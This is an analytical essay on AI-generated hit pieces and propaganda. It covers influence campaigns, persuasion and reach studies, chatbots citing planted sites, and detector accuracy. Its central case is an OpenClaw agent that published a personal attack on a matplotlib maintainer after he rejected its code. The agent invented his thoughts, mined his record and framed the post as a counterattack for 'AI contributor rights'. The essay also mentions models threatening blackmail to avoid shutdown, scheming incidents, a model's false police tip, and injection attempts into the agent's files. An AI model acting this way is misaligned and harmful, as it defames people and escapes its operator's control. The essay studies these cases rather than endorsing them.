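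By 2025, according to Recorded Future, CopyCop was running its own copies of openly available models. This meant that no AI company could read its prompts or close its accounts, the way OpenAI had with the Iranian network. OpenAI can still catch less careful groups. Its report *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a separate Russian campaign that used ChatGPT to promote a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

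### Targets, disguises and human work

| | Acutus | Iranian columnists | Storm-1516's Harris story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Critics of the AI industry and opponents of apparent clients | US and Israeli policy | One presidential candidate |
| What it concealed | The sponsor, and probably that its reporter was software | The writers' identities and country | That the station, the witness and the crash were invented |
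| Work left to people | Choosing topics and clicking through reviews | Running personas and getting past editors | Staging a video and arranging its spread |

Acutus automated the most and attracted hardly any readers. The other two campaigns had larger audiences, and their operators worked to get things a language model could not supply by itself. The Iranian network reached the readers of existing publications, which required editors to accept its articles. Storm-1516 built its own outlet but depended on a video and on other people's social media accounts. Audience size does not show whether a campaign changed anyone's mind. Three cases are also too few to show that human work brings readers, although Drew Chapin's largely automated sites had hardly any either.

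The targets also differed in their ability to respond. Harris was accused of something that had not happened, and reporters could check police records and trace the photograph. The US government did not need to clear its name after a critical column about the war. Sherman had made the remark on his podcast, so he could not disprove it, and the people Acutus had asked about him were his customers.

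## The hit piece published by an AI agent in February 2026

The AI agent MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh on its blog after he rejected its code for matplotlib. Its operator later denied asking for the post or reading it before it was published. The denial is plausible, but no outsider has seen everything the agent was told. Nobody has admitted to choosing Shambaugh as a target, whereas whoever ran Acutus presumably meant to target John Sherman.

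### From a rejected code change to an attack

Volunteers maintain matplotlib, which is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Anyone can propose a change by opening a pull request on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. A maintainer then merges the change or closes the request. Shambaugh wrote on The Shamblog that coding agents had brought a surge of poor requests. The project had responded by requiring any new code to involve a human who could show that they understood it.

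Shambaugh himself had found the change that caused the trouble. He had noticed that one way of combining lists of numbers was slower than another, timed both, and written up the solution as a "good first issue", a task set aside for people new to the project. He explained on The Shamblog that writing it up took longer than making the change himself would have, but would let a beginner learn how to contribute.

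The GitHub account crabby-rathbun took the task instead. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) dates its request to 9 February, though Shambaugh's record of the account's activity suggests the evening of the 10th. The agent edited three files and reported that this cut the operation's time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Willison (2026) noticed crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on the account's profile, which suggested a link to OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. A reader of The Shamblog traced the account's name to Mary J. Rathbun, an American zoologist who specialised in crustaceans.

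On 11 February Shambaugh closed the request, noting that the task was for human contributors. The same day the agent published "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", a post of about 1,100 words, and linked to it in a comment addressed to him under the closed request. It then wrote a second post about the first. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026) calls the attack a "counterattack" and includes "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back" among the lessons learned. The next steps it lists are to monitor whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down" and to document future incidents in support of "AI contributor rights". The post also records mundane problems, such as a badly formatted link that the agent had to delete and post again.

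The agent published an apology within about two days, but left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects. *The incredibly strange behavior of MJ Rathbun*, a post on the security company Sysdig's forum, reports that the attack was later removed, although copies survive.

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology to Shambaugh: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The operator did not explain why they had let the agent run for those six days. Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down, and the account became inactive. He also asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record.

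### What the post got right and what it made up

Some of the post was accurate, and that made the rest more convincing. These are its main claims:

| Claim in the post | Accuracy | What the post left out |
|---|---|---|
| Shambaugh closed the request because an AI agent had made it | True | The project required a human, and the task was for beginners |
| There was nothing wrong with the code | Nobody had found a fault at that point | The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth having |
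| Shambaugh decided that AI agents were not welcome | Misleading | He was applying the project's policy |
| Shambaugh asked himself, "If an AI can do this, what's my value?" | Invented | The agent had no access to his thoughts |
| He was insecure and protecting his "little fiefdom" | A guess about motive | He had given another reason |

The post introduces the invented thought with "Here's what I think actually happened", so a careful reader would take it as speculation. A few lines later, it states the guess as fact: "It's insecurity, plain and simple." Whether any of this was legally defamatory is a separate question.

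The agent searched Shambaugh's public record to support its guesses. Its second post includes the commands it used, under the heading "Research the target". One fetched his GitHub profile and another listed his contributions to matplotlib. The agent counted at least seven merged performance improvements by him, including one with a 25% speed-up. In the post, it used these facts to accuse him of hypocrisy. It argued that he had merged his own 25% improvement but closed the agent's 36% one, so he must have been protecting his ego.

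The two percentages in this argument measure different things. The agent's change saved about seven millionths of a second each time the operation ran, and a 25% saving on a slower operation could easily be worth more. A maintainer can also work on performance himself and still keep a small task for beginners. The post accused him of feeling threatened by the improvement, although he had found and timed it himself and offered it to newcomers.

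The agent also searched the wider internet for personal information about Shambaugh and used it to argue that he was "better than this". It described the closing of the request as discrimination and prejudice, which presents a rule about software as an injustice to a person. Someone who skims the post may not question the comparison.

Shambaugh's posts also warn of blackmail, citing Anthropic's tests, in which models threatened to reveal an extramarital affair to avoid being shut down. His own case wasn't quite blackmail, because the agent published straight away instead of first demanding something in return for its silence.

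### How the operator set up the agent

OpenClaw works with almost any language model and runs on the user's own computer. According to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), it also keeps its data there, with no central server between the user and the agent. No company could therefore switch off MJ Rathbun centrally. The operator ran the agent on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from their personal files, and gave it its own accounts.

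According to the operator's statement, which The Shamblog reproduces, the agent was told to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and open pull requests. It was also told to schedule reminders for itself to check for mentions of its name, look for new projects and respond to comments. The operator wanted to follow this work, including the agent's dealings with people on GitHub, through frequent blog posts instead of messages. Posting about a rejected pull request was therefore part of the agent's normal work, and only the contents of this post were unusual.

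Most of the operator's messages were five to ten words long. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew complaints, the operator wrote, "you should act more professional."

The operator also switched between models from several companies so that none of them could see everything the agent was doing. OpenAI uncovered the Iranian columnists partly by reading what they had typed into ChatGPT, but each company whose models ran MJ Rathbun would have had just part of the agent's record. Only the operator's machine could have held all of it.

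An OpenClaw agent starts each session by reading SOUL.md, a file in ordinary English that describes its personality. MJ Rathbun's file called the agent a "scientific programming God" and included the lines "Have strong opinions" and "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." The section headed "The Only Real Rule" read, "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game."

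After a polite refusal, a model acting as an ordinary coding assistant will probably thank the maintainer and look for another task. The file made a different response more likely. It described a brilliant programmer who expects bullying and doesn't back down when right, and the model had reason to think it was right because its code seemed to work. The line "Be resourceful" encouraged it to look things up before asking for help, and the blog gave it somewhere to publish. The ban on leaking private information did not prevent the attack, because Shambaugh's contributions were public. The ban on being an asshole should have prevented it, but that ban is vague, and a model that sees the maintainer as a bully may consider an attack on him fair.

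Shambaugh was surprised by how tame the file was. People who want a model to misbehave usually need a jailbreak, an elaborate prompt that gets around its safety training, and he found no sign of one. It is still hard to know how much the file contributed to the hit piece. A direct test would be to give several models the same refusal hundreds of times, with and without the file's combative lines, and count the attacks.

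It isn't clear who wrote those lines. The agent may have written some of them, since OpenClaw's standard file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it. The operator said they did not know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had appeared, and mentioned that the agent had spent time on Moltbook, a social media platform for AI agents. But the sentence under "Champion Free Speech" refers to the "USA 1st ammendment", and language models rarely misspell common words, so a person probably typed at least that part, even if the operator doesn't remember doing so.

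### Who chose the target

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person pretending to be an agent wrote it.

The best evidence against the last of these is the account's activity log. Shambaugh collected the account's GitHub activity, using a method suggested by a reader, Robert Lehmann, and posted the results on The Shamblog. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in. A person would have had to go without sleep and also research and write two posts of about a thousand words each very quickly.

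Shambaugh supports the possibility of a human impostor with an estimate by researchers at Tsinghua University that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. That figure has limited relevance here because Moltbook attracts people who want to show off what their agents can say, whereas this account spent most of three days on routine coding work. Shambaugh's estimate of 5% seems about right.

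The log also suggests that nobody started the session in order to attack Shambaugh, since it was already running when he closed the request. But it can't show whether the operator sent a message during those eight hours, because messages between operator and agent would not appear on GitHub. To see how much this matters, compare the two remaining explanations using Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the agent acted unprompted ÷ chance of the evidence if the operator ordered the attack)

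A 59-hour run is about equally likely either way, so the ratio in brackets is close to 1 and the odds hardly change. The same is true of the machine-like prose and the speed of the research. Shambaugh's odds of 75 to 20, nearly four to one, must therefore come from something else.

Some of the other evidence suggests that the operator didn't prompt the attack. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator was looking for a fight. The attack stayed online after the apology, as if no one was paying attention. An operator who habitually answered the agent with "you respond, dont ask me" would also have had little reason to dictate its reply to a closed pull request.

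The rest depends on trusting the operator, who is anonymous and has an obvious reason to deny ordering the attack. Shambaugh notes that the personality file in the operator's statement matches the one the agent posted, apart from a few missing lines at the end, but this is weak corroboration because the operator controlled both. The denial, as published on The Shamblog, also includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", though the surrounding sentences suggest that the operator left out a "not".

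The hit piece may also have had a financial motive. Someone created a cryptocurrency called RATHBUN within an hour or two of the story becoming popular on the forum Hacker News, though Shambaugh thinks it was probably opportunistic outsiders.

The agent's own account is confused and of little use. In a GitHub comment, it wrote that its operator had given it guidance about arguing with maintainers only after the attack, but it also wrote that it had deployed itself. When a language model describes its past, it produces a plausible account from whatever its files contain.

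Several observers questioned from the start whether the agent had acted alone. 404 Media thought there was no way to know. *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, suggested that a mixture of generated text and human intervention was likely. Daniel Feenberg commented under the security expert Bruce Schneier's post *Malicious AI* (2026) that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt.

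The operator's statement, which came out after 404 Media's article, only partly answers this objection. The personality file was only part of what the model read, since its prompts would also have included the operator's messages, its own notes, and comments by strangers on GitHub and Moltbook. A stranger could have slipped an instruction into those prompts, which Shambaugh's three explanations don't consider. Kim Bruning, a reader of The Shamblog, reported many attempts to do this in the agent's files on GitHub, though they may all have come after the incident was publicized.

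An unprompted attack is still the most likely explanation, but the public evidence is too weak to justify odds of nearly four to one. The operator could have ordered the attack with one short message, and only the missing records could rule out such a message.

### Whether the degree of autonomy matters

Shambaugh thinks people worry too much about whether somebody ordered the attack. If somebody did, he argues, then software has made it easy to harass people without being traced. Otherwise, software acted on its own to attack a person who was in its way. An agent that can end up writing a hit piece without being told to would also be easy to direct to write one.

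Shambaugh worried that an employer's AI system might find the post while reviewing a job application and report that he was a bigot. That damage would be the same whether or not a person had asked for the post.

The cause matters much more for preventing the next attack. Requiring operators to approve every post before it appeared would stop most unprompted attacks, but it wouldn't stop attacks that operators ordered, since they would approve those.

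It also affects how many attacks to expect. Manita and Amari cite a count of more than 41,000 OpenClaw installations that were exposed to the internet. Suppose 40,000 agents each have ten requests rejected in a month, and one rejection in 10,000 sets off an attack. These rates are invented, but they would produce

40,000 × 10 ÷ 10,000 = 40 attacks a month

without anyone wanting a single one. The number of ordered attacks depends instead on how many people hold a grudge and are willing to act on it, though each of them could run many agents.

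A reader of The Shamblog objected that blurring the line between what people do and what AI does lets people pass off deliberate harm as an innocent mistake. Shambaugh had pointed out that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post through their websites. The same reader replied that people would ask for an emotional response to discrimination, not a hit piece, and that this is how the post is framed.

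In *The Scott Shambaugh Situation Clarifies How Dumb We Are Acting*, Schneider (2026) called on whoever was behind the agent to take personal responsibility, and complained about people treating "useful electronic gadgets" as if they were human. He has a point, since even by the operator's own account, a person told the agent to publish often without asking first. But most people would judge using an agent to hurt someone more harshly than being careless with one.

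*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes how courts should handle harm done by agents and uses the case as one of four examples. The operator had authorised an open-ended task and a blog. Yao wants courts to ask where the agent departed from what it was authorised to do, with a log of the exchanges between person and agent as the main evidence. The question that Shambaugh considers secondary would then be close to the centre of the case.

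### The quarter of commenters who took the agent's side

Shambaugh thought the post had worked. On The Shamblog, he estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent. These comments usually appeared where people had linked directly to the agent's blog, and less often where readers had started with his account or the full GitHub discussion.

This was his impression from the comments he happened to see, not a count. People who comment on a story about AI and programming are not typical readers, and some of the commenters may have been AI agents. One commenter under his own post claimed to be an OpenClaw agent called Ember, though that one supported him.

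Even an accurate count would not show that the post had changed anyone's mind. Many programmers already believed that projects should judge code on its merits, and could have sided with the agent without believing its claims about Shambaugh's insecurity. One reader, John, commented under Shambaugh's account that Shambaugh should have rejected the code for its performance, and called the agents victims. The pattern in the links is more suggestive of persuasion, but people who already agreed with the agent would also be more likely to share its blog, and to share it with like-minded people.

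### Other projects and later incidents

The agent had also submitted code to SymPy, a Python library for algebra, on the day it attacked Shambaugh. Contributors there recognised the account a day later and found that their rules didn't cover it. Matplotlib banned autonomous agents, but SymPy's policy assumed that a person was using the AI and would answer for the result. Someone wrote on the project's mailing list that with an agent, "no human will be held accountable". Manita proposed an amendment on 13 February, which the project closed without adopting. The underlying issue was still open as of 7 May.

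Other projects have since named OpenClaw in their rules. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a survey of policies in popular open-source projects, found that most allow people to use AI but many forbid unsupervised agents. The python-attrs policy, for example, is "Absolutely no unsupervised agentic tools like OpenClaw". Such rules can keep an agent's code out, but matplotlib already had one, and enforcing it set off the attack.

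Users have reported many cases of AI agents ignoring their wishes. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes a search of more than 183,000 transcripts that people posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026. The search found 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour, such as disregarding direct instructions or lying to users. The paper defines scheming as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developers or users did not intend. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so extra attention probably doesn't explain the whole increase. The study covers many kinds of misbehaviour and gives no rate for attacks on named people.

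In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that in July one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. A false murder tip is potentially more serious than an angry blog post because it can send detectives after an innocent person. This one did less harm in practice because it was marked as spam. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, though they at least knew which company was responsible.

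## Whether generated articles persuade readers and reach them

What an article does to public opinion or to someone's reputation depends on how convincing it is, how many people see it and how long they can still find it. An article can do well on one of these and badly on the others. Acutus produced competent articles that hardly anyone read, while the false story about Kamala Harris reached millions of people within weeks. As a rough sum,

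people persuaded = readers per day × days findable × share of readers persuaded

Researchers know most about whether generated articles persuade readers, because persuasion is the easiest part to measure. They can pay people to read an article and then ask them what they believe.

### Experiments on single articles

The first experiments used models that are now long out of date. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) compared stories from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with an original news story. Readers mostly could not tell them apart. Partisanship affected how credible they found a story, but reading it did little to change their policy views. A Brookings article about the research, *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times*, adds that readers could spot grammatical and factual mistakes and still believe a story was authentic.

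Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, found a much larger effect with GPT-3, the next model in the series. They surveyed 8,221 US adults in December 2021. They took six short articles from covert propaganda campaigns that originated in Iran or Russia and summarized the main claim of each, for example that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall. GPT-3 then wrote three articles on each topic, using a sentence or two of the original and three unrelated propaganda articles as models of style. Each respondent rated four of the claims without reading an article and the other two after reading one.

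| What respondents had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| All 18 GPT-3 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, minus two that never made the claim | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from edited prompts | 46.4% |
| The best of three GPT-3 articles on each topic, from edited prompts | 52.7% |

An unselected GPT-3 article therefore raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points, compared with 23 for the original. The last figure in the table probably overstates how persuasive the model is, because the researchers chose the best article on each topic based on how respondents had reacted to it. A propagandist would have to guess which article was best or pay to test them.

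The two studies may have reached different results because they asked about different things. Few Americans had a settled opinion on whether Saudi Arabia had promised money for a wall, so a single article could give them one. People have more reasons for their views on foreign policy, so one article is less likely to change them. GPT-2's weaker writing may also explain part of the difference. If the kind of question is the main reason, a single article could also persuade readers of false claims about a stranger, since they usually know nothing that would contradict them.

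Goldstein and colleagues measured respondents' agreement right after they read an article. They then had to tell respondents that the articles came from propaganda sources, so the study can't show how long the new beliefs would have lasted. It also tested one article at a time, whereas real campaigns repeat their messages. People are more inclined to believe a claim they have seen before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025) describes how campaigns exploit this by posting the same message repeatedly from many accounts, a tactic known as CopyPasta. A language model can reword the message each time, so readers may take the copies for the independent views of many people.

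Generated falsehoods do not seem easier to recognise than those written by people. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025) cites an experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 people judged tweets. The participants recognised false tweets slightly more often when a person had written them than when a model had.

### A propaganda site before and after it adopted a language model

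Propagandists may not use language models the way researchers do in experiments. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a real case, DC Weekly, which belonged to a Russian influence operation and posed as an American news site with invented journalists. At first it copied articles word for word, mostly from the partisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced the original outlet's name with its own. On 20 September 2023 the wording suddenly became original, although the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles elsewhere. One article from that day contained a leftover notice crediting OpenAI's GPT-3.

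The researchers had downloaded a nearly complete record of the site before the BBC exposed it that December. They analysed the 22,889 articles it published between April and November.

After the switch, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period beforehand. A comparison with the two months just before the switch, when output had dropped sharply, would have exaggerated the increase. The operators also had the model score possible source articles for importance, and it gave a Fox News story about alleged abuses at the US tax agency a 75. The model may therefore have saved them time on choosing articles as well as on writing them.

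To measure the range of topics, the researchers used a statistical method that sorts words into 28 topics and estimates how much of each article belongs to each one. They then calculated every article's entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. An article entirely about one topic has an entropy of zero, and the figure rises as the article spreads across more of them. The average went from 0.29 before the switch to 0.45 after it, and it also rose when the researchers used other numbers of topics.

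This shows that the average article mixed more topics. Wack and colleagues take it as evidence that the site became broader, but a site with one single-topic article for each of the 28 topics would score zero. They also have more direct evidence of breadth. Before the switch, DC Weekly needed sources that already had the slant it wanted. Afterwards, it could take a story from a mainstream outlet, or one in Russian, and have the model translate it or add the slant. One leaked prompt specified a "cynical tone when discussing the US government, NATO, or US politicians".

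The mix of subjects changed too. A second program scored how strongly each article concerned a given subject, from 0 to 1. Between June and October the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime, while the score for US domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. Hamas's attack on Israel that October could have produced many articles mentioning guns, but the increases remained after the researchers controlled for discussion of Israel and Ukraine. They couldn't tell whether the operators had wanted more crime stories or whether the model's scoring happened to favour them.

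To test persuasiveness, the researchers randomly picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to American adults, 880 of whom they included in the results. Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement with their main claims. The older articles raised it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers also rated the site about equally credible for both periods, with a difference of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1.

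The survey used ten articles from each period, so it could have missed a modest difference. It also compared a model's rewrites with articles copied from professional partisan writers, and DC Weekly changed its sources when it changed its method, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the model's prose. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other changes inside the operation may have contributed to the increase in output, and the drop beforehand suggests that the operators were reorganising anyway.

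Publishing more articles persuades more people only if the articles reach enough additional readers. By Goldstein and colleagues' figures, an unselected GPT-3 article has about 83% (19.1 ÷ 23) of the effect of human propaganda. A site that switches to such articles and publishes 2.4 times as many would persuade about twice as many people (2.4 × 0.83) if each article drew as many readers as before. It would persuade about 17% fewer if the same readers were spread over more articles.

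### The argument that reach is the limit

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, think language models are unlikely to increase the spread of misinformation much. They argue that extra misinformation spreads only if people want more than they can find, or if it is in short supply. Neither seems true in general. False stories are already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user consumes very few of them. A small group of very active people, often strong partisans or people who distrust institutions, consumes most of them and has no trouble finding them. Attention is also limited, so a new false story mostly competes with existing ones. On this view, the main difficulty has always been reaching people, and language models don't make that easier.

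They also argue that better-written fakes would matter little, because most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would never see them. Models can help reliable outlets too, and reliable news is so much more common that the boost to misinformation's appeal would have to be 20 to 100 times larger than the boost to reliable news to outweigh it.

Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion from actual campaigns. In May 2024 he said that propagandists who used AI still had "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it", according to Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations tied to Russia, China and Israel*. He also warned that campaigns that fail for years "can suddenly break out if nobody's looking for them".

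OpenAI rates campaigns from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far material spreads beyond the accounts that planted it. None of the company's first five cases scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* describes a group that used ChatGPT to write articles for five websites posing as progressive or conservative outlets. The company found no sign that anyone had shared the articles on social media.

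*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviewed the evidence from the 2024 elections and concluded that traditional sources of influence had overshadowed generative AI. In June 2026 OpenAI reported on a Chinese campaign against American data centres and again found no meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own activity. The self-described expert community in Israel that Russian users promoted did a little better, at the lower end of category 3. Its social media posts got few views, but the associated Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

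These ratings cover only the campaigns that OpenAI caught, which excludes any that ran their own copy of an open model. They also measure spread rather than persuasion. Russia's Internet Research Agency, with about 400 staff and no modern language model, reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users around the 2016 election, but researchers still disagree about what difference it made.

The strongest reply to Simon and colleagues is that saving money on writing can help with distribution. A group that no longer needs 400 writers can spend the money on fake accounts and convincing websites, as Goldstein and colleagues point out. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), a study of people who make or counter propaganda in Taiwan and India, found that AI was useful for working across languages and for evading detection by people and software. A post that a platform fails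 to detect stays up longer and reaches more people, even if its wording is no more persuasive.

### Borrowing an audience

The most successful campaigns have reached readers through outlets that already had an audience. OpenAI compared the operations it exposed in October 2026 and found that those aimed at established media outlets seemed to have reached more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Middle East Monitor alone published at least 21 articles by four of the invented Iranian columnists. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University and worked on the DC Weekly study, told NPR that AI had made the language authentic enough for legitimate outlets, which an Iranian group would have struggled to achieve a few years earlier.

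This supports the claim that distribution is the limiting factor, but it weakens the claim that language models don't affect distribution. A model can write both a fluent column and a plausible covering letter to an editor, who can distribute the column by publishing it.

The Daily Kos column, however, needed no editor's approval, because it appeared in a community section where anyone can sign up and post without prior review by staff. Readers may therefore trust an article because of the outlet's well-known name, even though nobody at the outlet approved it.

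The widest-reaching operation OpenAI had seen relied even less on generated articles. Russian operatives claimed to have impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. A Polish outlet picked up the story, and a Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. The operatives mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. They also took credit for some events they had not caused, so their accounts may be unreliable.

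DC Weekly had a similar purpose. Its thousands of rewritten articles were probably there mainly to make the site look real to people who followed links to its invented stories. There were more than a dozen of these, including one that President Zelenskyy of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated that story on social media. A survey about the rewritten articles can't measure how much credibility they gave the invented ones.

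### How chatbots repeat planted articles

A planted article can also reach people who never visit the site, because many chatbots search the web before they answer. If only a few pages address the question, a planted one can shape the answer. A model can also learn from the article during training, when an AI company copies it along with much of the web. Taking the article down should eventually remove it from search results, but it won't remove what a model has already learned.

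In October 2026, NPR tested chatbots on the US midterm elections. It asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, credited him with the most detailed published plan, and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon looked like a local news site, but all 16 of its stories were about McCann. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited the network behind the Beacon in 19 responses, about half of those NPR collected. The security firm VisionHeight connected 37 sites to the network. NPR could not find out who ran them.

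McCann may well have had the most detailed plan, but the answer was still misleading because voters would have taken its source for independent local reporting. They were also less likely to notice this than visitors to the Beacon, who could see that it wrote about only one politician.

Huo (2026) reports in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that Google's products avoided promoting the sites. A company's choices about which sources to trust therefore matter, and the weakness isn't inherent in every system that combines a model with search.

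In an earlier audit that covered more chatbots, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, found that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network 33% of the time. The audit tested claims the network was known to have spread, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary answers. Invented events often have few other sources, because reporters rarely write about things that didn't happen. Similarly, NPR's test concerned House races, where detailed coverage of a candidate's policies can be thin. Estimating how often people encounter planted articles through chatbots would require a representative sample of the questions they ask.

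### When a small audience is enough

Simon and colleagues' argument is about society as a whole, but it suggests an exception for private individuals. Extra supply matters where demand is unmet or existing supply is limited, and both are often true of information about a private individual. An employer or landlord who searches for someone's name wants to learn about that person and may find only two or three pages. A generated attack could easily be one of them, and a chatbot asked about the same person would have little else to draw on.

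When an article attacks one person, who reads it matters much more than how many people do. Suppose an attack gets only 13 visitors, like a typical page on Drew Chapin's sites, but five of them are employers considering the same applicant. If it persuaded them at the rate measured for GPT-3's propaganda, about one of the five (5 × 0.191) would come to believe it, and the applicant could lose a job. That rate may be far too high or too low for accusations against a person, because these experiments did not test such accusations.

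Being easy to find also matters more for hit pieces than for propaganda. A column about the cost of a war loses most of its value when the war ends, but an accusation of theft can hurt someone whenever they apply for a job. Victims may never learn why they were rejected, so many cases will never lead to a complaint or lawsuit. Shambaugh's impression that a quarter of commenters sided with the agent is about the closest thing to a measurement of how well a generated hit piece persuades readers, and it included no comparison with people who hadn't read the post.

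Researchers could study how generated accusations affect hiring without harming anyone. They could give recruiters applications from invented candidates, along with search results for each name, and add a generated accusation to the results for a randomly chosen half of the candidates. The difference in interview offers between the two groups would measure the damage. Adding a third group, whose results included both the accusation and a correction, would show how much of the damage a correction can undo.

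## How generated articles are detected and what detection proves

People who suspect that a language model wrote an article seldom have the prompt or chat log, so they have to rely on other evidence. They can run the text through a detector, test it for a watermark, check any accompanying files for signed records, ask experienced readers, or investigate the author and the site. Even strong evidence of this kind establishes only part of what a victim or editor usually wants to know.

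### How detectors work

The best-known detector is Pangram, which Tyler Johnston used to check Acutus's articles. Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram dreams of a slop-free future* (2026) calls it popular among journalists. Ruberry's *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (2026) reports that it has been credited with exposing AI use at the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal.

*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes the simplest kind of detector. It uses a language model to calculate how likely each word was, given the words before it, and averages the results. Models tend to choose likely words, so a high average suggests generated text. But text that was in the model's training data can also get a high average. In late 2022, the science blogger Janelle Shane tested a passage from her own 2019 book, and one detector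 classified it as machine-written with 98.7% confidence, according to NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026). This may have happened because the detector's model was trained on her book.

Pangram's developers instead trained a neural network on pairs of texts, one written by a person and the other generated by a language model to match it in subject and length, so the network had to learn differences in the writing. The developers also looked for human texts that the network misclassified and trained it further on those.

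NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, used the detection program Pangram to screen papers in 2026 and explained how Pangram scores them. The program splits a text into windows of about 250 to 350 words, and a neural network estimates the probability that each window contains generated text. Pangram flags every window above 0.75. The score is the percentage of windows flagged, so an article with three flagged windows out of four scores 75%. Pangram can flag a window when only part of it is generated, so the score isn't the percentage of words a model wrote.

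The scores depend heavily on the size of the windows. NeurIPS (2026) reports that 42.7% of the papers scored at least 90% with the usual windows, but only 12.7% did with windows of about 100 words. Smaller windows also miss more AI-written text. Ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT all scored 100% with the usual windows, but three of them scored below 90% with the smaller ones.

In July 2026 the essayist Freddie deBoer, who says he never uses AI to write, found that Pangram labelled a 300-word section of one of his essays 100% generated. When he submitted the whole essay of about 5,000 words, the program labelled it 100% human. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) adds that the flagged section also passed when he broke it into pieces. Pangram probably divided the text into windows at different places each time. An accuser can sometimes get a different result by choosing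 which part of a text to submit.

### How often detectors are wrong

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts it wrongly labels as generated, and its recall is the share of generated texts it catches. Two independent tests measured both for the leading products. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on several kinds of writing, including 300 news articles from before 2020 and counterparts generated by four models. The research group Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages of blogs, fiction and scientific writing from before 2022, and on generated passages.

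| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written news wrongly flagged (2025) | 0.08% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Generated news missed, depending on the model (2025) | 0–0.3% | 0–1.7% | 0–1.0% |
| Other human-written passages wrongly flagged (2026) | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Passages from a simple prompt missed (2026) | 0% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Passages imitating a particular author missed (2026) | 10% | 11% | 18% |

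Detectors vary widely in accuracy. Jabarian and Imas also tested RoBERTa, a free, older detector, and it wrongly flagged 78% of the human-written news.

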